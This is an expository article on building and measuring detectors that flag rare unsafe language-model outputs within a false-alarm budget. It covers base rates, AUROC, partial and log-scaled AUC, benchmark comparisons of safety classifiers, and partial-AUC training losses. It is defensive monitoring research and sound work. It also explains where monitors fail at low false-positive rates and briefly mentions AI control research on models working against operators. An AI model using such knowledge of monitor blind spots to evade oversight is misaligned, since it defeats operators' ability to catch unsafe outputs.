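# Classifiers for flagging rare unsafe model outputs under low false-positive budgets

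## What does it mean to catch rare unsafe outputs within a false-alarm budget?

A language model in wide public use produces millions of replies a day. Nearly all are harmless, but a few give real help with a weapon or an attack on someone's network. Companies that run such models therefore use a separate detector to check each reply and flag the ones that look unsafe. The detector misses some unsafe replies and flags some harmless ones. Because harmless replies may outnumber unsafe ones by thousands to one, flagging even a small fraction of them can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. People working in medical screening and computer security faced the same problem decades ago.

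Here, an unsafe output is a completion (text the model generates) that is prohibited by the written policy the detector enforces. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its detectors from a list of natural-language rules under which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. Another operator could set different rules and classify the same text differently.

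### From score to flag

The detector gives each output a suspicion score and flags every output that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Some detectors are language models prompted to judge a text. Others are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers. Probes read the internal activations that the main model computes anyway, so they add very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens prompts sent to Google's model, where a score above the threshold triggers a countermeasure.

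A flag might trigger a refusal, a switch to a weaker model that is less useful to an attacker, or human review. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, so a flag from the first detector triggers only a further check. The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends heavily on what a flag triggers.

Six terms describe how well the arrangement works:

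- Base rate: the share of all outputs that are unsafe.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate: the share of unsafe outputs that the detector flags.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of safe outputs that the detector flags.
- Precision: the share of flagged outputs that really are unsafe.
- Flag rate: the share of all outputs that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly.
- False-alarm budget, written α: the highest false positive rate the operator accepts.

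Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, and never lowers either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which compares monitors with a model's own refusals, notes that any monitor catches more by flagging more. To make the comparison fair, it sets the monitor's threshold so that the monitor flags exactly as many harmless items as the model refused, then counts the harmful ones.

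### Why most flags can be wrong

If 100 of 1,000,000 outputs are unsafe, a detector with 80% recall flags 80 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe outputs, so only 80 of its 10,079 flags are correct, a precision of 0.8%. If the false positive rate is 0.05% and recall is unchanged, there are about 500 false alarms and precision rises to 14%.

Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A fraction πr of all outputs is both unsafe and flagged, and a fraction (1 − π)f is safe and flagged, so

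precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The ratio of correct to false flags equals π/(1 − π) times r/f. In the example, the odds that an output is unsafe start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag from a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate multiplies them by 80. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds that the flagged output is unsafe are still only about 1 to 125.

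Raising recall barely improves precision here. Even perfect recall at a 1% false positive rate would lift precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed the same effect for computer networks. He imagined a small installation that writes a million audit records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught all 20 with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower precision only from about 66% to 58%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails.

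The formula also shows why precision on a test set predicts precision in use so poorly. The examples below apply one detector, with 80% recall throughout, to traffic with different base rates.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 14% |

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, decline to report F1, a common summary that averages precision and recall, because a benchmark's builders set its share of harmful cases far above anything in deployment. Other researchers recompute precision at an assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, the rate of malicious user queries, which is admittedly only a proxy for how often models misbehave. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, assumes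 1%. At that rate, between 18% and 36% of the service's flags would be correct in the three harm categories where it raised any false alarms.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is too pessimistic depends on the policy, and for most policies nobody has published the rate. In a related problem, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Raicu reports in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. At about 18 billion messages a week, the volume given in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental*, that makes 1.8 million messages a week. The estimate counts signs of distress, not unsafe outputs, so it shows only that events this rare can matter at scale. It is also uncertain, since OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that small differences in measuring such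 uncommon events can change the reported numbers significantly.

When unsafe outputs are this rare, the flag rate and the false positive rate nearly coincide, because almost everything the detector flags is safe. At a 1% false positive rate, the flag rate in the example is 1.008%. The approximation becomes less accurate as the budget shrinks toward the base rate. At a 0.05% false positive rate, the flag rate is 0.058%, and a seventh of the flagged outputs are unsafe. Published figures sometimes fail to distinguish the two rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05%, defined as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary of the same work presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Both descriptions can hold only if correct refusals are a negligible share of the total.

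### Where the budget comes from

If people review the flags, the false-alarm budget depends mostly on staffing. Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on flags and clear ten an hour, for a total of 600 flags a day. If the model produces a million outputs a day and 80 of the flags are correct, that leaves room for 520 false alarms, or 0.052% of the safe outputs. A 1% false positive rate would require about 168 such reviewers. Pramod and colleagues describe review capacity as setting α in this way. They trace the practice to AI control, a line of research on supervising models that may be working against their operators. An influential 2024 set-up in that field allowed 2% of the model's runs to go to expensive human review.

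A false-alarm budget based only on reviewers' available hours can still be too high. In Axelsson's example, a single security officer with other duties monitors the alarms, and there are at most two real intrusions a day. Even if the officer could handle 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when one went off. An operator who depends on human attention therefore needs tolerable precision as well as a tolerable workload, and may have to set α lower than staffing alone would require.

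When a flag leads straight to a refusal, a false alarm harms the user. Anthropic says that refusing harmless queries frustrates users. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), who built a detector for Taiwanese usage at a telecom company's laboratory, write in *TWGuard* that in their field experience false positives can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Neither source quantifies the harm from one wrongful refusal. A false alarm does much less harm if it only sends the exchange to a second detector, so Cunningham and colleagues could let the first stage of their cascade raise far more false alarms than they would accept as refusals.

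When the costs of misses and false alarms are known, they can replace the false-alarm budget. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a system that drafts customer-service replies, and assumes that each error that reaches a customer costs $50 and each needless review by a senior agent costs $0.42. At those prices, the detector in the earlier example, with a 1% false positive rate, would save $4,000 from its 80 catches and incur about $4,200 in costs from its 9,999 false alarms. It would come close to breaking even despite a precision of 0.8%. If a miss cost $500, the same catches would save $40,000. Low precision alone is therefore not a reason to reject a detector, because its value depends on how much a false alarm costs relative to a miss.

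For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 5 on missed attacks and 50 on false alarms over ordinary harmless traffic. Because the weights apply to rates and safe prompts vastly outnumber attacks, the larger weight on false alarms does not mean that each one is considered worse than a missed attack. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would amount to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. They had first used a weight of 1 on misses, but changed it after it produced very high miss rates. They had also tried hard cutoffs on the false positive rate, but found the resulting metric too confusing because it changed abruptly. The final weights were a judgement about acceptable behaviour, and it is hard to see how they could have been anything else.

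### The problem, stated

Put together, the operator wants a scoring rule s and a threshold t that

maximise recall(s, t) subject to FPR(s, t) ≤ α.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the objective in this form for monitors of language-model agents and gives a benefit-minus-cost version as the alternative. In that version, loosening the threshold slightly is worthwhile as long as the extra catches are worth more than the extra false alarms cost. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs m, this holds while the slope of the ROC curve exceeds (1 − π)c / (πm). With the customer-service costs and a base rate π of 1 in 10,000, that slope is 84, so raising the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points must raise recall by at least 0.84 points. If the ROC curve is smooth and keeps flattening, each cost ratio corresponds to one false positive rate, so an operator who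 sets a budget also implicitly sets a cost ratio.

A false-alarm budget is practical because the false positive rate depends only on safe outputs. An operator can set the threshold from a sample of safe traffic without knowing the base rate of unsafe outputs or estimating the harm from a catastrophe. However, α is fixed, so it doesn't adjust when the right trade-off between false alarms and missed unsafe outputs changes, as it would if misuse rose tenfold.

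Once the scoring rule is fixed, the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps false alarms within the budget, but there may be no useful threshold that does. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor that gave about a quarter of harmless runs its maximum score, so no threshold that flagged anything could meet a 10% budget.

The budget also needs a unit, because the definitions above count single outputs, while a user experiences a conversation. Gao shows that with a 5% false positive rate per check and ten independent checks, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. By the same formula, a rate of 0.05% per reply becomes about 1% per conversation of twenty replies. Real scores within a conversation tend to be correlated, which reduces the effect, but an operator who promises users a 0.05% chance of interruption should still say whether that applies to each reply or to each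 conversation.

Ordinary training does not optimise for catching rare unsafe outputs within a false-alarm budget. In the million-output example, a classifier that calls every output safe is right 999,900 times, an accuracy of 99.99%, but catches no unsafe outputs. The detector with 80% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate makes about 520 mistakes (20 misses and 500 false alarms), so its accuracy is lower, at 99.95%. To beat the first classifier on accuracy, it would have to raise fewer than 80 false alarms, which means a false positive rate below 0.008%. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, and in natural traffic 9,999 of every 10,000 examples are safe, so the unsafe ones have very little influence on what the classifier learns. The resulting scores may still rank unsafe outputs near the top, in which case a lower threshold recovers them.

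Ordinary training can work well when unsafe examples are moderately rare. Chu and colleagues trained one version of their detector on data with a natural unsafe rate of about 7% and another on balanced classes. The first had a lower false positive rate (0.2% against 0.9%) but also lower recall (94.0% against 96.2%). The test set held only about 530 safe prompts, so the difference in false positives is one against five, and the balanced version had about a seventh as much training data. The result is some evidence that imbalance need not ruin a detector at 7%. It is little guide to performance at 0.01%, where a training set of the same size (16,267 prompts) would hold one or two unsafe examples. With a false-positive budget of 1% or less, only the far left of the ROC curve affects the outcome, a region that partial AUC measures and overall accuracy barely reflects.

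## Which measures show how a detector performs at low false positive rates?

The usual one-number summary of a detector is the area under its ROC curve, or AUROC. If TPR(f) is the detector's recall at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of f, then

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df.

The AUC is also the probability that a random unsafe output scores higher than a random safe one. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (Yang and Ying, 2022) credits this interpretation to Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper in *Radiology*. With n₊ unsafe and n₋ safe test examples, the estimate is the share of the n₊n₋ unsafe-safe pairs in which the unsafe example scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

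AUROC gives every safe example equal weight, including the great majority that no sensible threshold would flag. False positive rates between 0 and 1% make up a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a detector's recall in that range can change its AUROC by at most 0.01.

### Two curves

Detectors A and B are hypothetical. Detector A has recall f^0.05 at false positive rate f. Detector B ranks 2% of safe outputs above every unsafe output and the other 98% below, as could happen if legitimate toxicology answers scored higher than real weapon recipes. Its recall is therefore 0 up to f = 2% and 1 beyond.

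B has the higher AUROC, at 0.98 compared with 1/1.05, or 0.952, for A. With a 1% false positive budget, A catches 79% of unsafe outputs and B catches none. With a 3% budget, B catches all of them and A catches 84%. The better detector therefore depends on the budget, and AUROC doesn't show which one suits a given budget.

An AUROC has to be extremely high before it guarantees anything at a small budget. If recall at budget α is r, then recall is at most r to the left of α and at most 1 to the right, so AUROC ≤ 1 − α(1 − r). Rearranging gives

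r ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/α.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can have zero recall at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees only 50% recall. At a 0.05% false positive rate, AUROC must exceed 0.9995 to guarantee any recall. Real detectors usually do much better than this worst case, but AUROC alone doesn't show how much better.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The most direct measure is the recall a detector can reach within the budget:

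TPR@α = the largest TPR(t) over all thresholds t with FPR(t) ≤ α.

*WaveDetect* (2026), which detects machine-written text, defines its measure this way, with α set to 0.1%. The choice of measure can change how models compare. In an authorship-recognition test, *SPARC* (2026) found that two language models had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.790 and 0.789, but their recalls were 28% and 13% at a 1% false positive rate, and 12% and 1% at 0.1%.

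A detector with a high AUROC can also have disappointing recall at budgets well above 1%. One of Gao's monitors for language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positive cases under a 5% budget. Part of that shortfall came from Gao's use of conservative thresholds, which were certified to stay within the budget. On another test set, one such threshold produced a false positive rate of only 2.1%.

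Published comparisons often fix the score threshold instead of the false positive rate. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran their detector of harmful responses and an earlier one, Kelp, at a score threshold of 0.5. On one benchmark, their detector caught 87.0% of harmful responses at a false positive rate of 8.1%, while Kelp caught 82.4% at 6.7%. Their F1 scores were almost equal (0.734 and 0.735). If 1 in 10,000 responses were harmful, switching from Kelp to the newer detector at that threshold would add about 3,000 false alarms for each additional harmful response caught. An operator with a 1% false positive budget could not use either detector at that threshold, and would need to know how many harmful responses each one catches at a threshold strict enough to meet the budget.

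Recall at a fixed false positive rate is noisy because a handful of safe examples determine the threshold. With 1,000 safe test examples and a 1% budget, the detector may raise ten false alarms, so the eleventh-highest safe score sets the threshold. Another sample of 1,000 would contain different high-scoring examples, which could move the threshold. If many unsafe outputs score close to it, even a small shift changes recall a lot.

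The measure also requires graded scores, and many language models used as detectors answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Chu and colleagues recovered a score from the probability their model assigned to the first token of its answer. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ask a model to answer 1 or 0 and divide the probability of 1 by the combined probability of 1 and 0. When the model reasons before answering, the probability of the final token no longer reflects its confidence, so they ask for a score from 0 to 100 instead. But models that give their own scores tend to reuse a few round values, which turns the ROC curve into a few large steps. *SPARC* warns that recall at low false positive rates may then depend on the coarseness of the scores rather than on how well the model separates the classes.

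### Partial AUC

Averaging recall over a range of small budgets reduces the noise. Partial AUC, also called one-way partial AUC, is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate β:

pAUC(β) = ∫₀^β TPR(f) df = Pr(s(x₊) > s(x₋) and s(x₋) ≥ t_β),

where x₊ is a random unsafe output, x₋ a random safe one, and t_β the threshold at which the false positive rate is β. Yang and Ying list McClish's 1989 paper and Dodd and Pepe's 2003 paper as fundamental to the subject, and credit Dodd and Pepe with the probability form. The estimate compares each unsafe example only with the k highest-scoring safe ones, where k is n₋β rounded down.

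The raw area can't exceed β, so it is common to divide by β. The result is the average recall over budgets from 0 to β. For β = 1%, detector A scores 0.76 and detector B scores 0. A different convention, used in the scikit-learn software library, rescales the area so that guessing gives 0.5:

½ [1 + (pAUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)].

On that scale A scores 0.88 and B about 0.50. A published partial AUC is therefore hard to interpret without both β and the convention. The choice of β can also reverse a ranking, because A leads B for every β up to about 15% and B leads after that.

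Partial AUC includes recall values that may be too low to be useful. Suppose detector C catches 55% of unsafe outputs at every false positive rate up to 1%, while detector D catches none at rates up to 0.5% and all of them at higher rates. Over the range from 0 to 1%, C's average recall is 0.55 and D's is 0.50. An operator who must catch at least 80% of unsafe outputs can use only D, with a false positive rate above 0.5%.

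Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, proposed a measure for medical tests that adds a floor q on recall:

TPAUC(β, q) = ∫₀^β max(TPR(f) − q, 0) df.

Its largest possible value is (1 − q)β. With a floor of 80%, C scores 0 and D scores half the maximum. Yang and colleagues draw a similar reversal, in which a one-way area favours the curve that performs worse in the region doctors care about. In terms of pairs, the two-way measure compares the top β of safe outputs with the lowest-scoring 1 − q of unsafe ones, so it rewards a detector for raising the scores of the unsafe outputs that are hardest to catch. (The estimator that Yang and Ying print takes the lowest-scoring share q of unsafe examples, which doesn't match their own definition unless q is one half.)

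*DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) ranks detectors of AI-written text by two-way partial AUC first, because it is the most restrictive of the paper's four measures, and breaks ties with one-way partial AUC, then AUROC, then average precision. This order makes sense for someone who requires a minimum recall. But if no detector reaches that minimum within the false positive budget, they all score 0 on two-way partial AUC, which then can't show which came closest. Two-way partial AUC also uses only part of each class, so it needs more test data than one-way partial AUC for an equally precise estimate.

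### AUROC on a logarithmic scale

A partial area up to 10% draws nine tenths of its weight from false positive rates above 1%. Plotting the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis corrects this. The log-scaled AUROC between false positive rates a and b is

(1 / ln(b/a)) ∫ₐᵇ TPR(f)/f df.

At Anthropic in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this measure, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, to compare low-compute monitors in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates and recall at a single false positive rate too noisy. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same range for the same reasons.

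With these limits, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Detector A scores 0.80. Detector B scores 0.35 because it catches everything between 2% and 10%, even though it catches nothing at 1%. Half of the score comes from thresholds that an operator with a 1% budget can't use. Setting b to 0.01 and a to 0.0001 would exclude those thresholds and give B a score of 0, but it would require far more safe test data.

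Log-scale AUROC is still noisy. With 1,000 safe examples, false positive rates from 0.1% to just under 0.2% all allow exactly one false alarm, yet this range accounts for 15% of the score. Martin and Roger, who use the log scale for very strong classifiers and plain AUROC otherwise, report 95% intervals about 0.02 wide on a large dataset of requests for help with cyberattacks and about 0.05 wide on a smaller dataset of hidden reasoning. Differences of a few hundredths between detectors may therefore be noise.

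### Average precision and recall within the top k

Average precision is the mean of n₊ precision values, one for each unsafe output, measured with the threshold just low enough to flag that output. A safe output ranked near the top lowers the precision for every unsafe output below it, so the measure heavily penalises confident false alarms. Thorat and Caines consider this useful for checking student essays, where teachers soon lose trust in a detector that is confidently wrong.

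Recall within the top k is the share of all unsafe outputs that appear among the k highest-scoring outputs. It suits a team that can review a fixed number of outputs each day. In the earlier example, where reviewers can clear 600 flags a day, they would see 69 of the 100 unsafe outputs using A and none using B. When there are more unsafe outputs than k, even a perfect detector can't reach full recall.

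Both measures depend on the base rate, as the values for A and B show.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Changes with base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.98 | No |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.79 | 0 | No |
| Partial AUC, FPR up to 1%, divided by its maximum | 0.76 | 0 | No |
| Two-way partial AUC, FPR up to 1%, recall at least 50%, divided by its maximum | 0.51 | 0 | No |
| Log-scaled AUROC, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.80 | 0.35 | No |
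| Average precision, base rate 50% | 0.97 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Average precision, base rate 1% | 0.79 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Average precision, base rate 0.01% | 0.62 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Recall in the top 600 of a million, 100 unsafe | 0.69 | 0 | Yes |

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites earlier recommendations to use precision and recall when safe examples far outnumber unsafe ones, because ROC curves can overstate performance. But on a balanced test set, B's average precision is 0.92, which is as misleading as its AUROC. Giving each safe example more weight can reproduce the ratio of safe to unsafe outputs in deployment, but it also magnifies the noise from the few safe examples with the highest scores.

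### Harmful intent in twelve models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides the largest set of side-by-side figures. The study scores users' prompts, not model outputs, so it bears on this subject only by analogy. Its 12 small open models have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and come from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and one altered to no longer refuse requests. For each model, the detector is a single direction in the internal activations, and a prompt's score is how far its activations extend along that direction.

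Llorente-Saguer found each direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones. Another, Soft-AUC, starts from that difference and adjusts it to maximise a smooth version of AUROC. The test used 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless prompts, 250 of which superficially resemble harmful requests.

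Averaged over the 12 models, Soft-AUC reached an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 79.7% at a 1% false positive rate, while the simple difference reached 0.975 and 70.6%. The two methods differed by 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 points in recall. Soft-AUC gained between 14 and 19 points of recall in six of the models and less than 3 points in the other six.

Llorente-Saguer also reports 95% intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. For one altered Qwen2.5 model, Soft-AUC's interval is 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC and 45.5% to 84.0% for recall. If the threshold were known exactly, the recall interval from 670 harmful prompts would be only about 7 points wide. Most of the uncertainty in recall must therefore come from the threshold, which depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring harmless prompts.

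AUROC was even less informative when Llorente-Saguer moved a detector from one model to another. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3, the model's own direction had an AUROC of 0.979 and a recall of 75.1% at a 1% false positive rate. A direction found in the base version still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the tuned model, but its recall was only 17.5%.

The study ran four published safety detectors on the same prompts. Three are language models trained as classifiers, and Latent Guard is a probe.

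| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Soft-AUC direction, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Simple difference, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC ranks these six detectors in the right order but doesn't show how much they differ. All six score above 0.93, yet the best catches more than three times as many harmful prompts as the worst.

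WildGuard's near-perfect result also applies only to this test. When Garg and colleagues ran WildGuard on Qwen3-8B's completed responses on the S-Eval benchmark, its F1 was 0.093 with almost no false alarms, which implies recall of about 5%. The two tests used different material and thresholds, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither can substitute for the other.

### What a report should state

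Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting AUROC alongside at least one result at a false positive rate as low as the safe data can support, and describing where those data came from. For an operator with a false positive budget, the main result should be recall at that budget, along with the unit it applies to (a reply or a conversation). The number of safe examples limits how low a budget can be tested. With 750 safe examples, one false alarm is a false positive rate of 0.13%, so the test can't measure performance at 0.1%.

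The report should also show the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis, so that readers with other budgets can find their own operating point. A partial or log-scaled area under the curve helps when comparing many detectors, provided the report states the range of false positive rates it covers and how it is normalised. If the report gives precision or average precision, it should also give the base rate. Each recall figure needs an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the threshold and the number of unsafe examples caught.

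The source of the safe examples can matter more than the choice of measure. At a 1% false positive rate, ShieldGemma caught between 80% and 95% of harmful prompts when the safe prompts were ordinary instructions, depending on where the harmful prompts came from. It caught between 15% and 31% when the safe prompts were lookalikes, meaning harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its overall figure of 30% comes from a test in which a third of the safe prompts were lookalikes, and ordinary traffic may have a different mix. The Soft-AUC directions, however, had higher recall against lookalikes than against ordinary instructions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their harmless test prompts include many edge cases, so they expect false positive rates on that set to be significantly higher than in typical use. A report should therefore break its results down by source and include a sample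 of the traffic the detector will screen.

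## How is a detector trained to maximise partial AUC?

Most detectors are trained to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that compares each example's predicted probability with its label, regardless of how other examples score. For example, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses plain cross-entropy to train a small neural network that detects harmful prompts from the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's final hidden state at the prompt's last token. Partial AUC depends on how unsafe examples rank against the highest-scoring safe ones, so training for it requires a different loss.

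A partial AUC loss concentrates training on the ranking errors that matter within the false-positive budget. Real detectors rank some texts wrongly whichever loss they are trained with, because training data are limited and a simple model, such as a linear probe, usually can't represent the true probability that each text is unsafe. If cross-entropy training found those probabilities, no other loss could do better, because ranking texts by them gives the highest possible recall at every false positive rate, by a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933.

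### Counting only the top of the ranking

For false positive rates up to β, with k again equal to βn₋ rounded down, the estimate of partial AUC divided by its maximum is

pAUC = (1 / n₊k) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(xᵢ) > s(zⱼ)].

Here xᵢ runs over all unsafe examples, zⱼ over the k highest-scoring safe ones, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a detector scores three unsafe outputs at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. It also scores ten safe outputs, two at 0.90 and 0.70 and the other eight below 0.40. The unsafe outputs outscore ten, nine and eight safe ones respectively, so AUROC is 27/30, or 0.90. If the false-positive rate is capped at β = 20%, partial AUC counts only the k = 2 highest-scoring safe outputs, those at 0.90 and 0.70. The unsafe output at 0.95 outscores both, the one at 0.80 outscores one, and the one at 0.40 outscores neither, so partial AUC is 3/6, or 0.50.

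Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, can't work on this count directly. A small change in a score usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is almost always zero. The usual remedy is a smooth penalty on the gap d between an unsafe score and a safe one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *When AUC meets DRO*, used the squared hinge,

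ℓ(d) = max(0, 1 − d)².

In the example, the correctly ordered pair 0.95 and 0.70 has a loss of 0.56, while the wrongly ordered pair 0.40 and 0.90 has a loss of 2.25. The average over the six pairs is 1.24. Training on this loss most strongly raises the score of the unsafe output at 0.40 and lowers the score of the safe output at 0.90.

The partial loss uses only two of the ten safe outputs, which makes a large difference. If the other eight all score 0.10, the same penalty summed over all thirty pairs applies 59% of its total downward push to those eight, even though every unsafe output already outscores them.

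A harder problem is that the top k safe examples change during training. Once training lowers the score of the safe output at 0.90, another safe output may replace it in the top k. The three methods below differ mainly in how they handle this.

### A convex problem for linear detectors

Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, set out a method that they had first presented at two conferences in 2013. They replaced the selection of the top k with a maximum. Choose any two of the ten safe outputs and count the wrongly ordered pairs. The outputs at 0.90 and 0.70 give three errors out of six, and no other choice gives more, because a higher-scoring safe output always produces at least as many errors as a lower-scoring one. In general,

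1 − pAUC = max over Z of [1 − AUC(unsafe examples, Z)],

where Z is any set of k safe examples.

Narasimhan and Agarwal then replaced the error count with the hinge penalty, max(0, 1 − d). For a linear detector, the penalty on any one set Z is a convex function of the detector's weights, so the maximum over the sets is convex too. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution.

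They solved the problem as a structural support vector machine, a formulation with a separate constraint for every set Z combined with every possible ordering of its pairs. Even the small example has 45 sets with up to 64 orderings each. A cutting-plane algorithm avoids listing them all:

1. Solve for the weights with no constraints.
2. Score every safe example with those weights and take the k highest.
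3. Mark each pair in which the unsafe example fails to lead by more than 1. These marks define the constraint that the current weights violate most.
4. Add that constraint, solve again, and repeat until no constraint is violated by more than a set tolerance.

One of their tests used false positive rates close to those that matter here. The data were 102,294 candidate regions from breast X-rays, of which 623 were malignant, and the range of false positive rates, about 1.3% to 2.0%, was based on radiologists' surveys. An extension of the method to ranges that start above zero reached a normalised partial AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.612 for a support vector machine trained on the full AUC. On 240,249 pairs of yeast proteins, with ranges up to 5% and up to 10%, training on partial AUC almost always did better than training on the full AUC. The advantage was larger when training data were scarce,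 which is where theory suggests a specialised loss can help most. These comparisons don't include cross-entropy.

### Worst-case weights for neural networks

A detector that fine-tunes a language model can't rescore every safe example before each update. It learns from minibatches, which are small random samples of the data. For this setting, Zhu and colleagues used distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the average loss under the least favourable weighting of the examples. If ℓᵢⱼ is the penalty for unsafe example i against safe example j, the loss for example i is

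Lᵢ = max over p of [Σⱼ pⱼℓᵢⱼ − λD(p)],

where the weights pⱼ are non-negative and sum to 1, and D(p) measures how far they are from equal.

In one version, D only caps each weight at 1/k. The least favourable weighting then puts 1/k on each of the k largest penalties, so Lᵢ is their mean, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. Since the penalty grows as the gap shrinks, the largest penalties come from the highest-scoring safe examples. Averaging Lᵢ over the unsafe examples therefore gives exactly the smooth partial AUC loss.

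The mean of the k largest penalties can also be found without sorting:

Lᵢ = min over τᵢ of [τᵢ + (1/k) Σⱼ max(0, ℓᵢⱼ − τᵢ)].

For the unsafe output at 0.80, the two largest penalties are 1.21 and 0.81, with a mean of 1.01. Setting the cut-off τᵢ to 0.5 gives 0.5 + (0.71 + 0.31)/2, which is also 1.01. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, SOPA, stores one τᵢ for each unsafe example. In each minibatch, it updates the model using only the pairs whose penalty exceeds τᵢ. It then raises τᵢ if more than a share β of the batch's safe examples had penalties above it, and lowers τᵢ if fewer did.

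The other version sets D to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The loss becomes

Lᵢ = λ log[(1/n₋) Σⱼ exp(ℓᵢⱼ/λ)],

and each safe example gets a weight proportional to exp(ℓᵢⱼ/λ). The cut-off disappears, and every safe example keeps some influence. The table gives the weights for the unsafe output at 0.80 when the eight low-scoring safe outputs are at 0.10. The values of λ are the three that Zhu and colleagues tried.

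| Version | Weight on safe output at 0.90 | Weight on safe output at 0.70 | Combined weight on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 10 | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| KL, λ = 1 | 23% | 16% | 61% |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Cut-off, k = 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Training with a large λ is close to training on the full AUC, while a λ near zero leaves only the highest-scoring safe example in the loss. Zhu and colleagues tested randomly generated models and found that, for a given false positive limit, some λ brought the soft loss close to the exact one. But λ has no fixed relation to that limit, so it has to be tuned on held-out data.

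The log of a minibatch average is a biased estimate of the log of the full average, so SOPA-s, the algorithm for the KL version, stores a running average of exp(ℓᵢⱼ/λ) for each unsafe example. This takes little memory when unsafe examples are rare.

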